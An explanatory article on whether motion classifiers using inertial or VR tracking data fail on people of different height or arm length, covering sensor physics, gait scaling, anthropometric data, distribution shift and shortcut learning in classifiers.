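# Do motion classifiers that rely on body-dependent features fail on people of different height or arm length?

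## What does a motion classifier measure, and what counts as failing on a new person?

A motion classifier is a program that takes readings from sensors on a person's body and returns the name of an action, such as walking, climbing stairs or raising a hand. Researchers call this task human activity recognition. Fitness trackers use it to log exercise, and the same methods are used in health monitoring and gesture control. Developers usually record volunteers performing known actions, fit the program to those recordings, and then release it to other people, some of whom will be taller or shorter than the volunteers or have longer or shorter arms. Whether these differences cause errors depends first on what the program measures.

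### From a wrist movement to a label

Most activity recognition starts from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines an accelerometer with a gyroscope. The accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes. It also registers gravity, so a watch lying on a table reads about 9.8 m/s² rather than zero. The gyroscope measures speed of rotation about the same three axes. Neither instrument measures the device's position. Phones, watches, rings, glasses and virtual reality headsets all contain IMUs, according to the survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

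Take a woman walking down a corridor with a smartwatch on her left wrist. Her arm swings like a loose pendulum, and the gyroscope readings rise and fall with the swing. The accelerometer readings are messier. They mix the changing speed of the wrist with a jolt each time a foot lands, and with gravity, which moves from one axis to another as the forearm tilts. At every instant the watch produces six numbers, three from each instrument. Cai and colleagues write such a recording as a table $X$ with $T$ rows, one for each moment, and $D$ columns, one for each sensor axis (here $D = 6$). The classifier is then a function

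$$f: X \mapsto y, \qquad y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_C\}$$

that assigns to the table one label $y$ from a fixed list of $C$ activities.

Before the classifier labels anything, software filters high-frequency noise out of the raw readings and puts them on a common scale. It then cuts the stream into short windows, which the classifier labels one at a time. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for activity recognition under changed conditions, uses windows of 6 channels by 128 readings for UCI-HAR, a widely used set of smartphone recordings. At 50 readings a second, each window covers about two and a half seconds of movement and contains 768 numbers. Another dataset in the benchmark has 45 channels, from five positions on the body with three sensors at each and three axes per sensor. Windows can also overlap. For a set of muscle-signal recordings, *HAROOD* moves a window of 200 readings forward by 100 at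 a time, so each window shares half its readings with the next.

The older way to label a window is to compute features, which are summary quantities an engineer picks in advance, such as the mean of each channel, its variance, or the strength of the signal at different frequencies. For the woman in the corridor, one of the frequency features would show a peak at the rhythm of her arm swing. A decision tree or a similar method then uses these values to label the window. The newer way is to feed the 768 numbers into a neural network, which forms its own features during training. Finding out what those features respond to takes extra work.

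The wearer's height and arm length do not enter as numbers at any step in this sequence. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran their experiments on recordings with a common sampling rate, common units and gravity removed. Clean-up steps like these make data from different phones comparable, but they do not correct for differences in height or arm length and were never meant to.

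Virtual reality headsets and hand controllers also contain inertial sensors, but the tracking system combines these with cameras or other fixed references and outputs each device's position in the room, in metres, along with its orientation. Body size can therefore be read almost directly from the raw data. When the user stands upright, the vertical coordinate of the headset is roughly eye height, and the largest distance between headset and controller gives a fair estimate of reach. Any trace of body size in a watch recording is indirect, because it has to come through accelerations and rotations (the next section works out how large it is).

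### Body-dependent features and shortcuts

Suppose a developer wants to detect the label "hand above head" from controller data, and records volunteers who are all about 175 cm tall. A program that uses only the controller's height above the floor can do very well on these volunteers with a single cut-off at 175 cm.

A body-dependent feature is a quantity computed from the signal whose value changes with the wearer's body size even when the action is the same. Controller height is one example. The controller's height relative to the headset depends on body size far less. The definition specifies the same action because people also move differently for reasons other than body size. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) lists age, gender and physical fitness among the attributes that change how individuals carry out the same activity. An 80-year-old may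 walk more slowly than a 25-year-old of identical build. A classifier may well fail on the older walker, but limb length would not be the reason.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably among the people who will use the system. Shortcuts occur throughout machine learning, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify the pictures by location. Both location and shape predicted the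 label in the training pictures, so testing on similar pictures could not have revealed the problem.

A real case closer to motion data is a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

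The 175 cm cut-off is a shortcut of the same type. Among volunteers of that height, "controller above 175 cm" and "controller above the head" pick out the same moments, so more recordings of the same volunteers would support both rules equally. Some body-dependent features are not shortcuts. The variance of wrist acceleration may shift somewhat with arm length and still separate sitting from running for every adult. A body-dependent feature becomes unreliable when it varies about as much between bodies as between labels.

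### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Napoli and Borin describe a setting by the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, which is how often each combination of sensor input $X$ and label $Y$ occurs. They count a change of users, device or sensor position as a meaningful shift, but not a conversion of the readings from one unit to another, because the process that generated the data stays the same.

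The joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

The first factor describes which inputs occur, and the second describes which label goes with a given input. A new user can change either one, and the consequences are quite different.

In the controller example, a very tall user might reach up and raise the controller to 210 cm, higher than any value in the training recordings. The relation between height and label is unchanged, because at 210 cm practically anyone's hand is above their head. Only $P(X)$ has changed, which is usually called covariate shift. The simple cut-off rule handles this case, but a more flexible model may not.

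A controller held at 170 cm is 20 cm above the top of a 150 cm woman's head but 17 cm below the top of a 187 cm man's. The same input needs opposite labels, so $P(Y \mid X)$ depends on who is using the system. This is concept shift, the more serious of the two kinds of shift. Recording more short and tall volunteers would fill a gap in $P(X)$, but it cannot fix a program whose only input is controller height, because no single label at 170 cm is right for both people.

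The kind of shift depends on what the input contains. If the developer adds headset height as a second input, the conflict at 170 cm mostly disappears, because the two numbers together now determine the label for both users. The remaining problem is covariate shift, where a new user produces pairs of numbers that were rare or absent in the training data, but the relation between pairs and labels stays the same. A watch has no second device to provide a comparison. A brisk swing of a short arm and a gentler swing of a long arm can produce similar accelerations at the wrist, although the gyroscope readings would differ. Only measurement can show whether such overlaps ever occur between motions with different labels.

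### How much adults differ in size

The US National Center for Health Statistics measures a sample of the population in person. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for August 2021 to August 2023, weighted to represent the country. The table gives the figures for adults aged 20 and over, in centimetres. One in twenty people falls below the 5th percentile and one in twenty above the 95th.

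| Measure | Sex | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Women | 149.6 | 161.2 | 172.5 |
| Height | Men | 162.2 | 175.2 | 187.2 |
| Upper arm length | Women | 32.4 | 36.1 | 39.8 |
| Upper arm length | Men | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| Upper leg length | Women | 31.9 | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| Upper leg length | Men | 35.8 | 41.0 | 45.9 |

From the 5th percentile of women to the 95th percentile of men, height increases by 25% and upper arm length by 34%. Within one sex the range is narrower, about 15% for height and 22% for upper arm length. A system for adults has to tolerate differences of this size. Children extend the range much further. Boys aged 8 and 9 average 134.6 cm in height, with an upper arm of 28.7 cm.

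The arm figures cover only the upper arm, from the top of the shoulder to the point of the elbow, and leave out the forearm and hand. Staff measured it with a tape, which probably adds some spread to the figures. Only about a quarter of the people selected for the survey took part in the examination. These limitations don't matter much here, because the question is whether bodies differ by 3% or by 30%.

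Height is also an imperfect guide to arm length. Women aged 80 and over are on average 6.7 cm shorter than women in their twenties (156.8 against 163.5 cm), but the average upper arm is 36.0 cm in both groups. Men show the same pattern. A training group of students would therefore differ from older users in height but very little in upper arm length, and a test that checks only height could miss users with unusually long or short arms.

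Small training groups are likely to lack people at the extremes of body size. If 15 men and 15 women are drawn at random from the US adult population, the chance that no man is above the 95th percentile for men is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%. The chance that no woman is below the 5th percentile for women is the same, so the chance that the group lacks at least one of these extremes is about 71%. Real volunteers are rarely a random sample, so the true chance is probably higher.

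### What failure means, and when body size can cause it

A classifier with a fixed list of labels always returns one of them, so failure on a new person appears only as a higher share of wrong labels. An average over all users can hide this almost completely. If 95 users out of 100 get 95% accuracy and the other five get 60%, the overall accuracy is still above 93%. The relevant measure is per-person accuracy for people whose data played no part in training.

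A large drop in performance on new people does not show that their body size caused it. Napoli and Borin cite earlier work with drops of up to roughly 40% on unseen users or datasets, and Cai and colleagues quote 42.4% for mixed changes of conditions. But a new dataset usually brings new phones, sensor positions and recording procedures as well as new people. Sensor position alone has a large effect. Napoli and Borin measured how easily a simple classifier could tell two sets of recordings apart, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). Moving the sensor to another part of the body, with the same people and devices, gave an average of 0.91. Switching to a different dataset with roughly the same sensor position, which changes the people and much else, gave 0.78. A fair test of body size therefore has to compare new people outside the training group's size range with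 new people inside it, and keep everything else as equal as possible.

Body size can cause a failure only if the feature varies with body size, the classifier uses that feature, and the users differ in size from the people in the training group. In the controller example, the developer could replace controller height with height relative to the headset, which would barely vary with body size. A classifier that had both measurements might rely only on the relative one, so the variation in the other would do no harm. If every user were 175 cm tall, the crude cut-off would keep working and nobody would notice that it was crude.

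The three conditions are necessary for a noticeable failure, but they do not guarantee one. Even when a feature varies with arm length, the classifier relies on it, and the new person's arms are unlike those in the training data, the feature's values may shift too little to change the label of a window. The following sections cover each condition in turn, starting with the physics of how each signal changes with limb length.

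## Which motion signals change with height and arm length?

When a person rests one elbow on a table and swings the forearm up and down, a watch on that wrist moves in an arc around the elbow, with a radius that depends on forearm length. For the same rotation, this radius affects the accelerometer reading but not the gyroscope reading. But people with longer arms may also move at a different pace, which can cancel or reverse the effect of the radius.

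### The accelerometer equation

Let $r$ be the distance from elbow to watch and $\theta$ the angle of the forearm. The position of the watch is

$$p = r\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$$

Differentiating once gives the velocity, which points along the arc and has size $r\omega$, where $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. Differentiating again gives two accelerations. The tangential acceleration $r\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which $\omega$ changes, also points along the arc and appears whenever the swing speeds up or slows down. The centripetal acceleration $r\omega^2$ points towards the elbow and is present even in a steady swing, because the watch keeps changing direction.

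In normal use the elbow moves too, and the accelerometer also registers gravity. The full reading is

$$f = a_{\text{joint}} + r\alpha\,\hat{t} - r\omega^2\,\hat{r} - g$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the direction along the arc, $\hat{r}$ the direction from elbow to watch, and $g$ the downward pull of gravity. When nothing moves, only $-g$ remains.

Saito, Sai and colleagues (2025), in *Gait Analysis Using Walking-Generated Acceleration Obtained from Two Sensors*, applied the three-dimensional version of this equation to five men walking in time with a metronome, with a sensor on each shin. The gyroscope supplied $\omega$ and $\alpha$, but the researchers had to enter $r$ separately, with the sensors roughly 20 cm below the knee. The reading along the shin stayed near 10 m/s² for most of the stride, and most of that was gravity. The gravity part depends on the limb's tilt, not its length, so a short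 and a long forearm held still at the same angle give the same reading.

The elbow swings around the shoulder, so the joint term $a_{\text{joint}}$ contains another tangential and another centripetal acceleration, with the length of the upper arm as the radius. The shoulder moves with the trunk, which rises and falls with each step. During walking, the accelerometer reading at the wrist therefore depends a little on the forearm, the upper arm and the legs.

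The gyroscope reading is $\omega$, because every point on a rigid limb turns at the same rate. Sliding a sensor along a limb changes $r$ just as lengthening the limb would, so research on misplaced sensors is relevant here. Banos, Toth and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with the Effects of Sensor Displacement in Wearable Activity Recognition*, point out that sliding the sensor doesn't change the gyroscope reading, while an accelerometer generally reads higher on the lower arm than on the upper arm. The order can reverse in push-ups, because the hands stay on the floor. *Gait Partitioning Methods*, a review of ways to divide walking into phases, also notes that gyroscopes don't need careful placement on the limb.

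### Tracked positions

A virtual reality system outputs the position $p$ itself, which is proportional to $r$. *VR ProfiLens* (2026), a study of what apps can infer about headset users, treats the headset's highest vertical position as standing or sitting height and a controller's sideways position as arm span. *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (Nair, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) checked estimates of this type against tape measurements. Fifty people played an escape-room game that led them to stretch out both arms at one point. Estimated height was within 5 cm of the measured value for 76% of players, and estimated arm span was within 7 cm for 78%.

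Estimates of the length of a single arm from the same data explained only 1% to 2% of the variation between players, because the system had no reliable centre point to measure from. The headset is not at the shoulder, and people lean and turn their heads, so the distance from headset to controller is a much noisier measure of one arm than the distance between the two controllers is of both arms.

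Even when controller positions are measured relative to the headset, a longer arm puts a fully extended hand farther away. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) compares three headset-relative encodings: position, velocity, and acceleration. Taking rates of change to get velocity and acceleration removes any constant offset in position, but not the factor $r$, which multiplies all three.

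### What stays constant when the arm is longer?

We can't tell from the equation alone whether a longer forearm gives a larger reading, because $\omega$ may also differ between people. An elbow-to-wrist length of 0.22 m is short for an adult, and 0.28 m is fairly long. The forearms of ten adults in Fridolfsson, Börjesson and Arvidsson (2018), *A Biomechanical Re-Examination of Physical Activity Measurement with Accelerometers*, averaged 0.261 m, with a standard deviation of 0.020 m.

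Both people swing the forearm at the same rate, 6 rad/s (a little under one turn per second), as they might when following the beat of an exercise class. Their gyroscope readings are identical, but the centripetal acceleration $r\omega^2$ is 7.9 m/s² for the short forearm and 10.1 m/s² for the long one, which is 27% higher.

If both people move the hand at the **same speed** of 1.5 m/s, perhaps to follow a moving object, the gyroscope reading is $\omega = v/r$, or 6.8 rad/s for the short forearm and 5.4 rad/s for the long one. The centripetal acceleration is now $v^2/r$, which falls from 10.2 m/s² for the short forearm to 8.0 m/s² for the long one.

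**Time grows with the square root of length.** A pendulum four times as long, for example, takes twice as long to swing. If the short forearm turns at 6 rad/s, the long one turns at 5.3 rad/s, and the centripetal acceleration is 7.9 m/s² for both. The size difference then appears only in the gyroscope reading and the movement's frequency, which are both 11% lower for the long forearm.

The tangential acceleration follows the same pattern. If two people swing through the same angle, both accelerations are proportional to $r/T^2$, where $T$ is the time the swing takes. The effect of arm length on acceleration therefore depends on how $T$ changes with arm length, which is determined by how people move and can't be derived from the arm's geometry.

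Engineers rarely give a classifier the raw centripetal acceleration. They may use its variance, which scales with the square of the signal, so with the same rotation, a 27% rise in acceleration becomes a 62% rise in variance. If the software doesn't remove gravity, the relative difference shrinks. At the lowest point of a swing around a stationary elbow, gravity adds 9.8 m/s² to both readings, giving 17.7 and 19.9 m/s², a difference of 12%.

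Yin, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shape-aware Inertial Poser* why dividing every acceleration by the wearer's height does not correct for body size, even when the joint rotations are exactly the same. Swinging a limb produces acceleration in proportion to bone length, but twisting it around its own axis produces acceleration that depends on its thickness, and a body in mid-jump falls at the same rate whatever its size. The researchers tested height scaling in a system that reconstructs posture from six inertial sensors, using dance movements transferred to simulated bodies 0.8 to 1.2 m tall. The average joint position error was 9.1 cm with height scaling, 6.9 cm with an existing system that made no correction for size, and 5.2 cm with a neural network that adjusted the accelerations using the full body shape.

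The simulated bodies kept the original dancers' joint rotations and, apparently, their timing. Under this same-rotation assumption, smaller bodies produce smaller accelerations. Real children may well move faster than a shrunken adult would, so the simulation probably overstates the difference between body sizes for some movements.

### Walking and the Froude number

For walking, there is a theory of how timing should change with size. While one foot is on the ground, the hips travel over it along an arc whose radius is roughly the leg length $L$. At walking speed $v$, staying on that arc takes a centripetal acceleration of $v^2/L$, which gravity has to provide. The Froude number is the ratio of the two:

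$$Fr = \frac{v^2}{gL}$$

Walking becomes impossible in theory above a Froude number of 1, because gravity is too weak to keep the body on its arc over the leg. An average person reaches this limit at about 10 km/h, according to *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity*, which traces the Froude number back to William Froude's work on comparing ships of very different sizes.

Under the principle of dynamic similarity, walkers of different sizes with the same Froude number should move in the same way apart from scale. Distances such as step length grow in proportion to leg length, times grow with its square root, and forces stay the same relative to body weight (Usherwood 2013, *Constraints on muscle performance provide a novel explanation*). Equal force per unit of weight implies equal acceleration, so this is the square-root case again, applied to legs. Dynamic similarity is a reasonable first guess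 for people who choose their own pace, because preferred walking speed corresponds to a Froude number close to 0.25 across body sizes (*Estimation of Quasi-Stiffness of the Human Hip in the Stance Phase*).

A worked example can start from the measurements of Swinnen, Hoogkamer and colleagues (2026), in *Body anthropometry affects spatiotemporal preferences in walking and running*. Their 103 runners had an average leg length of 0.91 m, and at 1.25 m/s (a Froude number of 0.175) they took 1.85 steps per second. Now take a person with 0.80 m legs and another with 1.00 m legs, close to the extremes of that group, both walking at the same Froude number. Step frequency falls with the square root of leg length:

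$$1.85 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.91}{0.80}} = 1.97 \qquad\qquad 1.85 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.91}{1.00}} = 1.76$$

The shorter person takes 118 steps a minute at 1.17 m/s, and the taller one takes 106 at 1.31 m/s. If both walk on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s, their step rates move further apart, to about 121 and 104, because the shorter person has to speed up and the taller one has to slow down.

A classifier may not detect this difference. The two walkers differ by 0.2 Hz, but a window of about two and a half seconds, as in the UCI-HAR smartphone recordings, separates frequencies only in increments of about 0.4 Hz. A longer window would show the difference more clearly.

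### Measurements on adults and children

Swinnen and colleagues tested how much of the variation in gait the Froude number accounts for. The runners walked at two speeds and ran at four on a treadmill that recorded the force of each footfall. The researchers divided leg length and gravity out of each gait measure, then fitted a model with the Froude number as the only predictor. The model explained 71% to 92% of the variance in the walking measures. For running, it explained from 1% (the time each leg spends swinging forward) to 94% (stride length).

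The walking figures mostly reflect speed, so they are weaker evidence that leg length governs gait than they appear. The average Froude number was 0.175 at the slower walking speed and 0.45 at the faster one, while differences in leg length changed it by only 0.01 to 0.02 at either speed. Almost any measure of gait changes between a stroll and a very brisk walk, and the variation the model explains includes that change.

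The spread between people at one speed is a better indication of the effect of leg length. Leg length had a standard deviation of 4 cm. If every runner had followed the scaling in the worked example, stride frequency at 1.25 m/s would have had a standard deviation of a little under 0.03 Hz. The actual figure was 0.04 Hz, so other influences of about the same size may have contributed. One of them is foot weight. In walking, people whose foot and shoe were 10% heavier relative to body mass had a stride frequency about 1.3% lower. Total body mass had no detectable effect on stride frequency, although heavier runners kept each foot on the ground for longer. The earlier studies that Swinnen and colleagues cite report correlations between body or leg length and stride frequency ranging from −0.77 to 0.1.

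Size differences are much larger among young children. *Comparison of spatiotemporal gait parameters and their variability in typically developing children* (Rygelová, Uchytil and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of 64 children aged 2, 3 and 6 walking at their own pace. The average step took 0.38 s at age 2 and 0.44 s at age 6, a rise of 16%. The reported step lengths imply that leg length was about 0.37 m at age 2 and 0.53 m at age 6, so the square-root rule predicts a 19% rise in step time. After the researchers adjusted for leg length, the age groups no longer differed significantly in speed, step length or step time.

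Some differences remained. The youngest children placed their feet further apart for their size, and their step times varied about twice as much from one step to the next, which points to balance and coordination more than to leg length. *The scaling or ontogeny of human gait kinetics and walk-run transition* also starts from the observation that human gait departs from dynamic similarity as size and age change. The square-root rule approximates self-paced walking fairly well but shouldn't be applied much beyond it.

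Fridolfsson and colleagues put an accelerometer on the right hip of ten children aged about 10, ten adolescents aged about 15 and ten adults, who walked and ran on a treadmill at set speeds. The children averaged 140 cm in height, the adolescents 170 cm and the adults 174 cm. The researchers processed the same recordings in several ways. One was the method behind ActiGraph counts, the most common accelerometer measure in physical activity research. This method filters out most of the acceleration signal above 1.66 Hz and adds up the rest over time.

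With ActiGraph's narrow filter, the age groups differed significantly at every speed up to 10 km/h. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 10 Hz, no significant differences remained. Without such a filter, the children produced slightly more acceleration than the adults, whereas the standard counts give them less. This happens because the children took about half a step more per second at a given speed, and the narrow filter discarded much of this faster movement. ActiGraph counts reflected almost only how far the body moved up and down, whereas counts with the 10 Hz filter reflected vertical movement and step frequency about equally.

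A routine clean-up step can therefore make a feature depend on body size even when the raw recording barely does. With only ten people per group, the study may have missed real differences. Age also changed along with size, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, the adolescents were nearly as tall as the adults and stepped at about the same rate, but they produced fewer counts with each of the count filters because their bodies rose and fell less with each step.

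In *Actigraph Accelerometer-Defined Boundaries for Sedentary Behaviour and Physical Activity Intensities*, Pulsford, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2011) studied 53 children who were all about seven, which removed most of the age difference. Each child wore an accelerometer at the waist during seven activities, from lying down to basketball, and set their own pace. Height was significantly related to the accelerometer counts only in slow walking, where it explained just over 5% of the variance ($p = 0.04$). Even this result may be a false positive, since seven independent tests at the usual threshold have about a 30% chance of producing at least one.

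The children's heights had a mean of 132.9 cm and a standard deviation of 6.5 cm, or about 5% of the mean. That percentage is slightly higher than among US men, so unusually uniform heights do not explain the weak result. However, the result comes from counts that use the narrow filter, recorded by a sensor at the waist, which does not swing on the end of an arm. A wrist accelerometer could respond more strongly to size, especially when something other than the wearer sets the pace.

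### Features ranked by dependence on body size

The table shows how common features change under the three assumptions when every body length grows by 27%. That is the difference between the two forearms above, and it is close to the range of adult height. The figures apply when both people move through the same angles and no filter removes part of the signal.

| Feature | Same rotation | Same hand speed | Time grows with square root of length | Dependence on body size |
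|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset height when standing | +27% | +27% | +27% | Strong in every case |
| Distance between controllers, arms outstretched | +27% | +27% | +27% | Strong in every case |
| Variance of wrist acceleration, gravity removed | +62% | −38% | 0 | Very strong or absent, depending on pace |
| Peak wrist acceleration, gravity removed | +27% | −21% | 0 | Strong or absent, depending on pace |
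| Hand speed | +27% | 0 | +13% | Moderate |
| Rotation speed and swing frequency | 0 | −21% | −11% | Moderate, absent if something else sets the rhythm |
| Average acceleration on each axis in a still posture | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Limb angle or controller orientation in a given pose | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

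## Why would a classifier come to rely on body size?

A classifier can come to rely on body size in two ways. The first is a scale error, where the classifier uses a feature that does distinguish the actions, but with a cut-off that suits only the limb lengths in the training group. The second is a label correlation, where the people with one label are shorter on average than the people with the other, so body size itself helps predict the label.

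### Scale errors

Suppose a fitness program has to tell slow arm swings from fast ones. Every volunteer swings a straight arm at 4.0 rad/s for "slow" and 4.8 rad/s for "fast", and every volunteer measures 0.50 m from shoulder to wrist. That distance is about a third of a person's height, so these are small adults of around 150 cm. With gravity removed, the centripetal acceleration $r\omega^2$ at the wrist, in m/s², is

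$$0.50 \times 4.0^2 = 8.0 \qquad\qquad 0.50 \times 4.8^2 = 11.52$$

A cut-off halfway between, at 9.76 m/s², sorts every training swing correctly. But if a man about 187 cm tall with a 0.62 m arm wears the watch, his slow swing produces $0.62 \times 4.0^2 = 9.92$ m/s², and the program wrongly classifies it as fast. A cut-off on the gyroscope reading at 4.4 rad/s would work for both him and the volunteers, because that reading does not depend on arm length.

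Both rules sort every training swing correctly, so the training data provide no reason to choose the gyroscope. Acceleration is also a sensible feature here because faster swings produce more of it, and only the number 9.76 is specific to the volunteers' arms.

The error is a narrow one, though. The man's arm is 24% longer than the volunteers', and anything up to 22% longer would have been fine. If the fast swing is $k$ times as fast as the slow one, the halfway cut-off works for arm lengths between

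$$\frac{1+k^2}{2k^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+k^2}{2}$$

times the training length. For $k = 1.2$, as here, that means from 15% shorter to 22% longer. For $k = 1.1$ the margin shrinks to roughly 10% either way, which many adults would exceed. For $k = 2$ it runs from 37% shorter to 150% longer, and no adult would come near the upper limit. Scale errors should therefore affect pairs of similar actions much more than pairs like sitting and running.

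The gyroscope rule works only because the labels refer to a fixed speed of rotation. If "fast" means fast for the wearer, it can fail. If the tall man's arm swung with the timing of a pendulum, his two swings would be 3.6 and 4.3 rad/s. Both are below the 4.4 rad/s cutoff, so the gyroscope rule would call his fast swing slow. His accelerations would match the volunteers', so the accelerometer rule would be right.

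### Label correlations

Suppose a clinic records the walking of 100 patients with a movement disorder and 100 healthy controls. Eighty of the patients and 20 of the controls are short. Uneven step timing is a genuine sign of the disorder, and 75 of the patients and 25 of the controls show it, regardless of height.

A rule that calls every short person a patient is right for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. A rule based on step timing is right for 150, or 75%. Combining the two does not help, because when they disagree, height is right for 40 people and timing for 30, so height is always more likely to be right. The most accurate classifier for this clinic therefore uses only height and ignores the symptom. A test on new people from the same clinic would again give about 80%, so it would not reveal the problem.

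| Rule | Training clinic (patients shorter) | Hospital where height is unrelated to diagnosis | Hospital where controls are shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short people are patients | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| People with uneven steps are patients | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The height rule does no better than chance at a hospital where half of each group is short, and much worse than chance at one where the correlation is reversed.

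Real patient groups do differ in size from their controls. *Assessing movement quality in individuals with Duchenne muscular dystrophy utilizing accelerometry* compares 100 boys and young men who have this muscle-wasting disease with 92 healthy ones. The groups did not differ significantly in age, but the patients were shorter, with a median height of 142.2 cm against 147.0 cm. The heights overlap so much that, judging by the reported quartiles, height alone would classify fewer than 60% of the participants correctly. Ability to walk would be a much better clue, since 53 of the patients could not walk and all of the controls could. Boys with Duchenne are also often short for their age, partly because steroid treatment slows growth, so the height difference might well persist at other hospitals, but a classifier that relied on it would be more likely to mistake a short healthy boy for a patient.

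*A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion* (Gabet, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) used depth-camera recordings of 3,414 adults' movements to predict thousands of health measures. The recordings predicted body mass index (BMI) with a correlation of 0.90, so a classifier trained on them without adjusting for body size could easily use size as well as movement. The recordings do contain more than body size, since movement still improved the predictions in all 18 body systems for men and in 17 of 18 for women after adjustment for age, height, BMI and abdominal fat.

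### Why the type of task matters

In activity recognition, every volunteer usually performs every action. If 30 volunteers each supply 100 slow swings and 100 fast ones, the mix is half and half at every height, so height alone doesn't help predict the label. It can help only in combination with other information. For instance, a network could benefit from inferring the wearer's arm length and using it to correct the accelerometer reading. Scale errors are the main risk in such tasks.

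A diagnosis, by contrast, stays the same in all of a person's recordings, and so do height, arm length, posture and shoe size. If any of these traits differs between the groups, a classifier can use it as a proxy for the label. Diagnostic tasks are therefore vulnerable to label correlations. They can also have scale errors, for example if a cut-off for step length was set using unusually tall patients.

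Body size can correlate with the label even in activity datasets. For example, if the oldest volunteers are also the shortest and skip the jumping exercise, being short predicts "not jumping".

### Can a classifier read height from movement?

The clinic's height rule depends on knowing who is short, which a phone or watch would have to infer from movement. *Identifying User Traits by Mining Smart Phone Accelerometer Data* (Weiss and Lockhart, 2011) was an early attempt to do this. Volunteers, mostly students, walked for 5 to 10 minutes with a phone in a pocket. To make the task easier, the researchers left out people of medium height and classified the rest as short (165 cm or less) or tall (178 cm or more). They computed 43 features from each 10 seconds of accelerometer data and tested each person with a model trained on all the others. Three standard methods were right for 79% to 86% of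 the 42 people, compared with 52% for always guessing "tall".

Predicting the actual height went much less well. The best method had an average error of 8.2 cm, compared with 9.1 cm for guessing the group's average height every time. The neural network's average error was 9.9 cm, which was worse than guessing the average.

*One Small Step for a Man* (Riaz, Vögele and colleagues, 2015) sorted 26 adults into three height classes using a single step recorded by one inertial sensor. On people absent from the training data, accuracy was 84% with the sensor on the lower back, 83% on the chest, 73% on the wrist and 68% on the ankle. Always guessing the largest class, which contained 10 of the 26 people, would give about 38%. Predictions of height in centimetres were again poor. The typical error was 9.1 cm in a group whose heights had a standard deviation of 10.2 cm, so the sensor accounted for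 only about a fifth of the variation.

Height itself may account for only part of this success. All eight people in the shortest class were women, and their average age was 56, compared with 45 in the other two classes, so a classifier that recognised older women would have done well. The most useful single feature at the lower back was the mean front-to-back acceleration. Over a whole step of steady walking, the accelerations from movement nearly cancel out, so this mean mostly reflects gravity and how far the sensor tilts. That suggests the feature captures posture or the shape of the back more than leg length. Riaz and colleagues did repeat the height classification within each sex and got 89% to 95%, but steps from the same person appeared in both the training and test data for that analysis.

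More recent models are trained on far more data. In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) trained a network on wrist acceleration from about 91,000 people, then used a simple linear model to predict personal characteristics from its output. In UK Biobank participants who were not in the training data, the linear model scored 0.996 at telling men from women, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its BMI predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the true values. Predictions from only the mean and spread of acceleration scored no more than 0.64 for sex in any of the four study populations, and had a correlation of at most 0.28 for BMI. Wang and colleagues did not report predictions of height. But sex accounts for about half of the variation in adult height, going by the US figures, so a network whose output reveals sex also provides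 a rough measure of height. This network used a whole day of movement, and the same predictions would be harder for a classifier that uses only a few seconds at a time.

Headset data also carry information on arm length. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) collected recordings from players of the rhythm game *Beat Saber* and asked them for their measurements. A network then sorted players it had not seen into two groups for each measurement, mostly with the middle of the range left out. It was right for 87% of players on height, 75% to 77% on the length of each arm, and 69% on arm span, compared with 50% for guessing. In the earlier escape-room game, Nair and colleagues could hardly estimate the length of a single arm. The newer result may be partly because sorting people into two groups is easier than estimating a length,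 and partly because tall people have long arms. The researchers warn that some of their predictions may work through a related trait, such as predicting marital status from age.

These results support little more than a coarse reading of body size, roughly "short" or "tall". In the clinic example, if the classifier can tell short people from tall ones only 86% of the time, the height rule's accuracy in the training clinic drops from 80% to 71%, below the 75% for step timing. Based on accuracy alone, the classifier should then rely on step timing, the symptom, but research on shortcut learning suggests that it may rely on height anyway.

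### Why training favours an easy cue

Geirhos and colleagues gave an early general account of shortcut learning in 2020. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. The study used artificial datasets with two features. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the shortcut feature matched it less often but had larger values. When the shortcut's values were large enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature. In one setting, where the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and was 64 times larger, deeper networks relied on it more than shallow ones did. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

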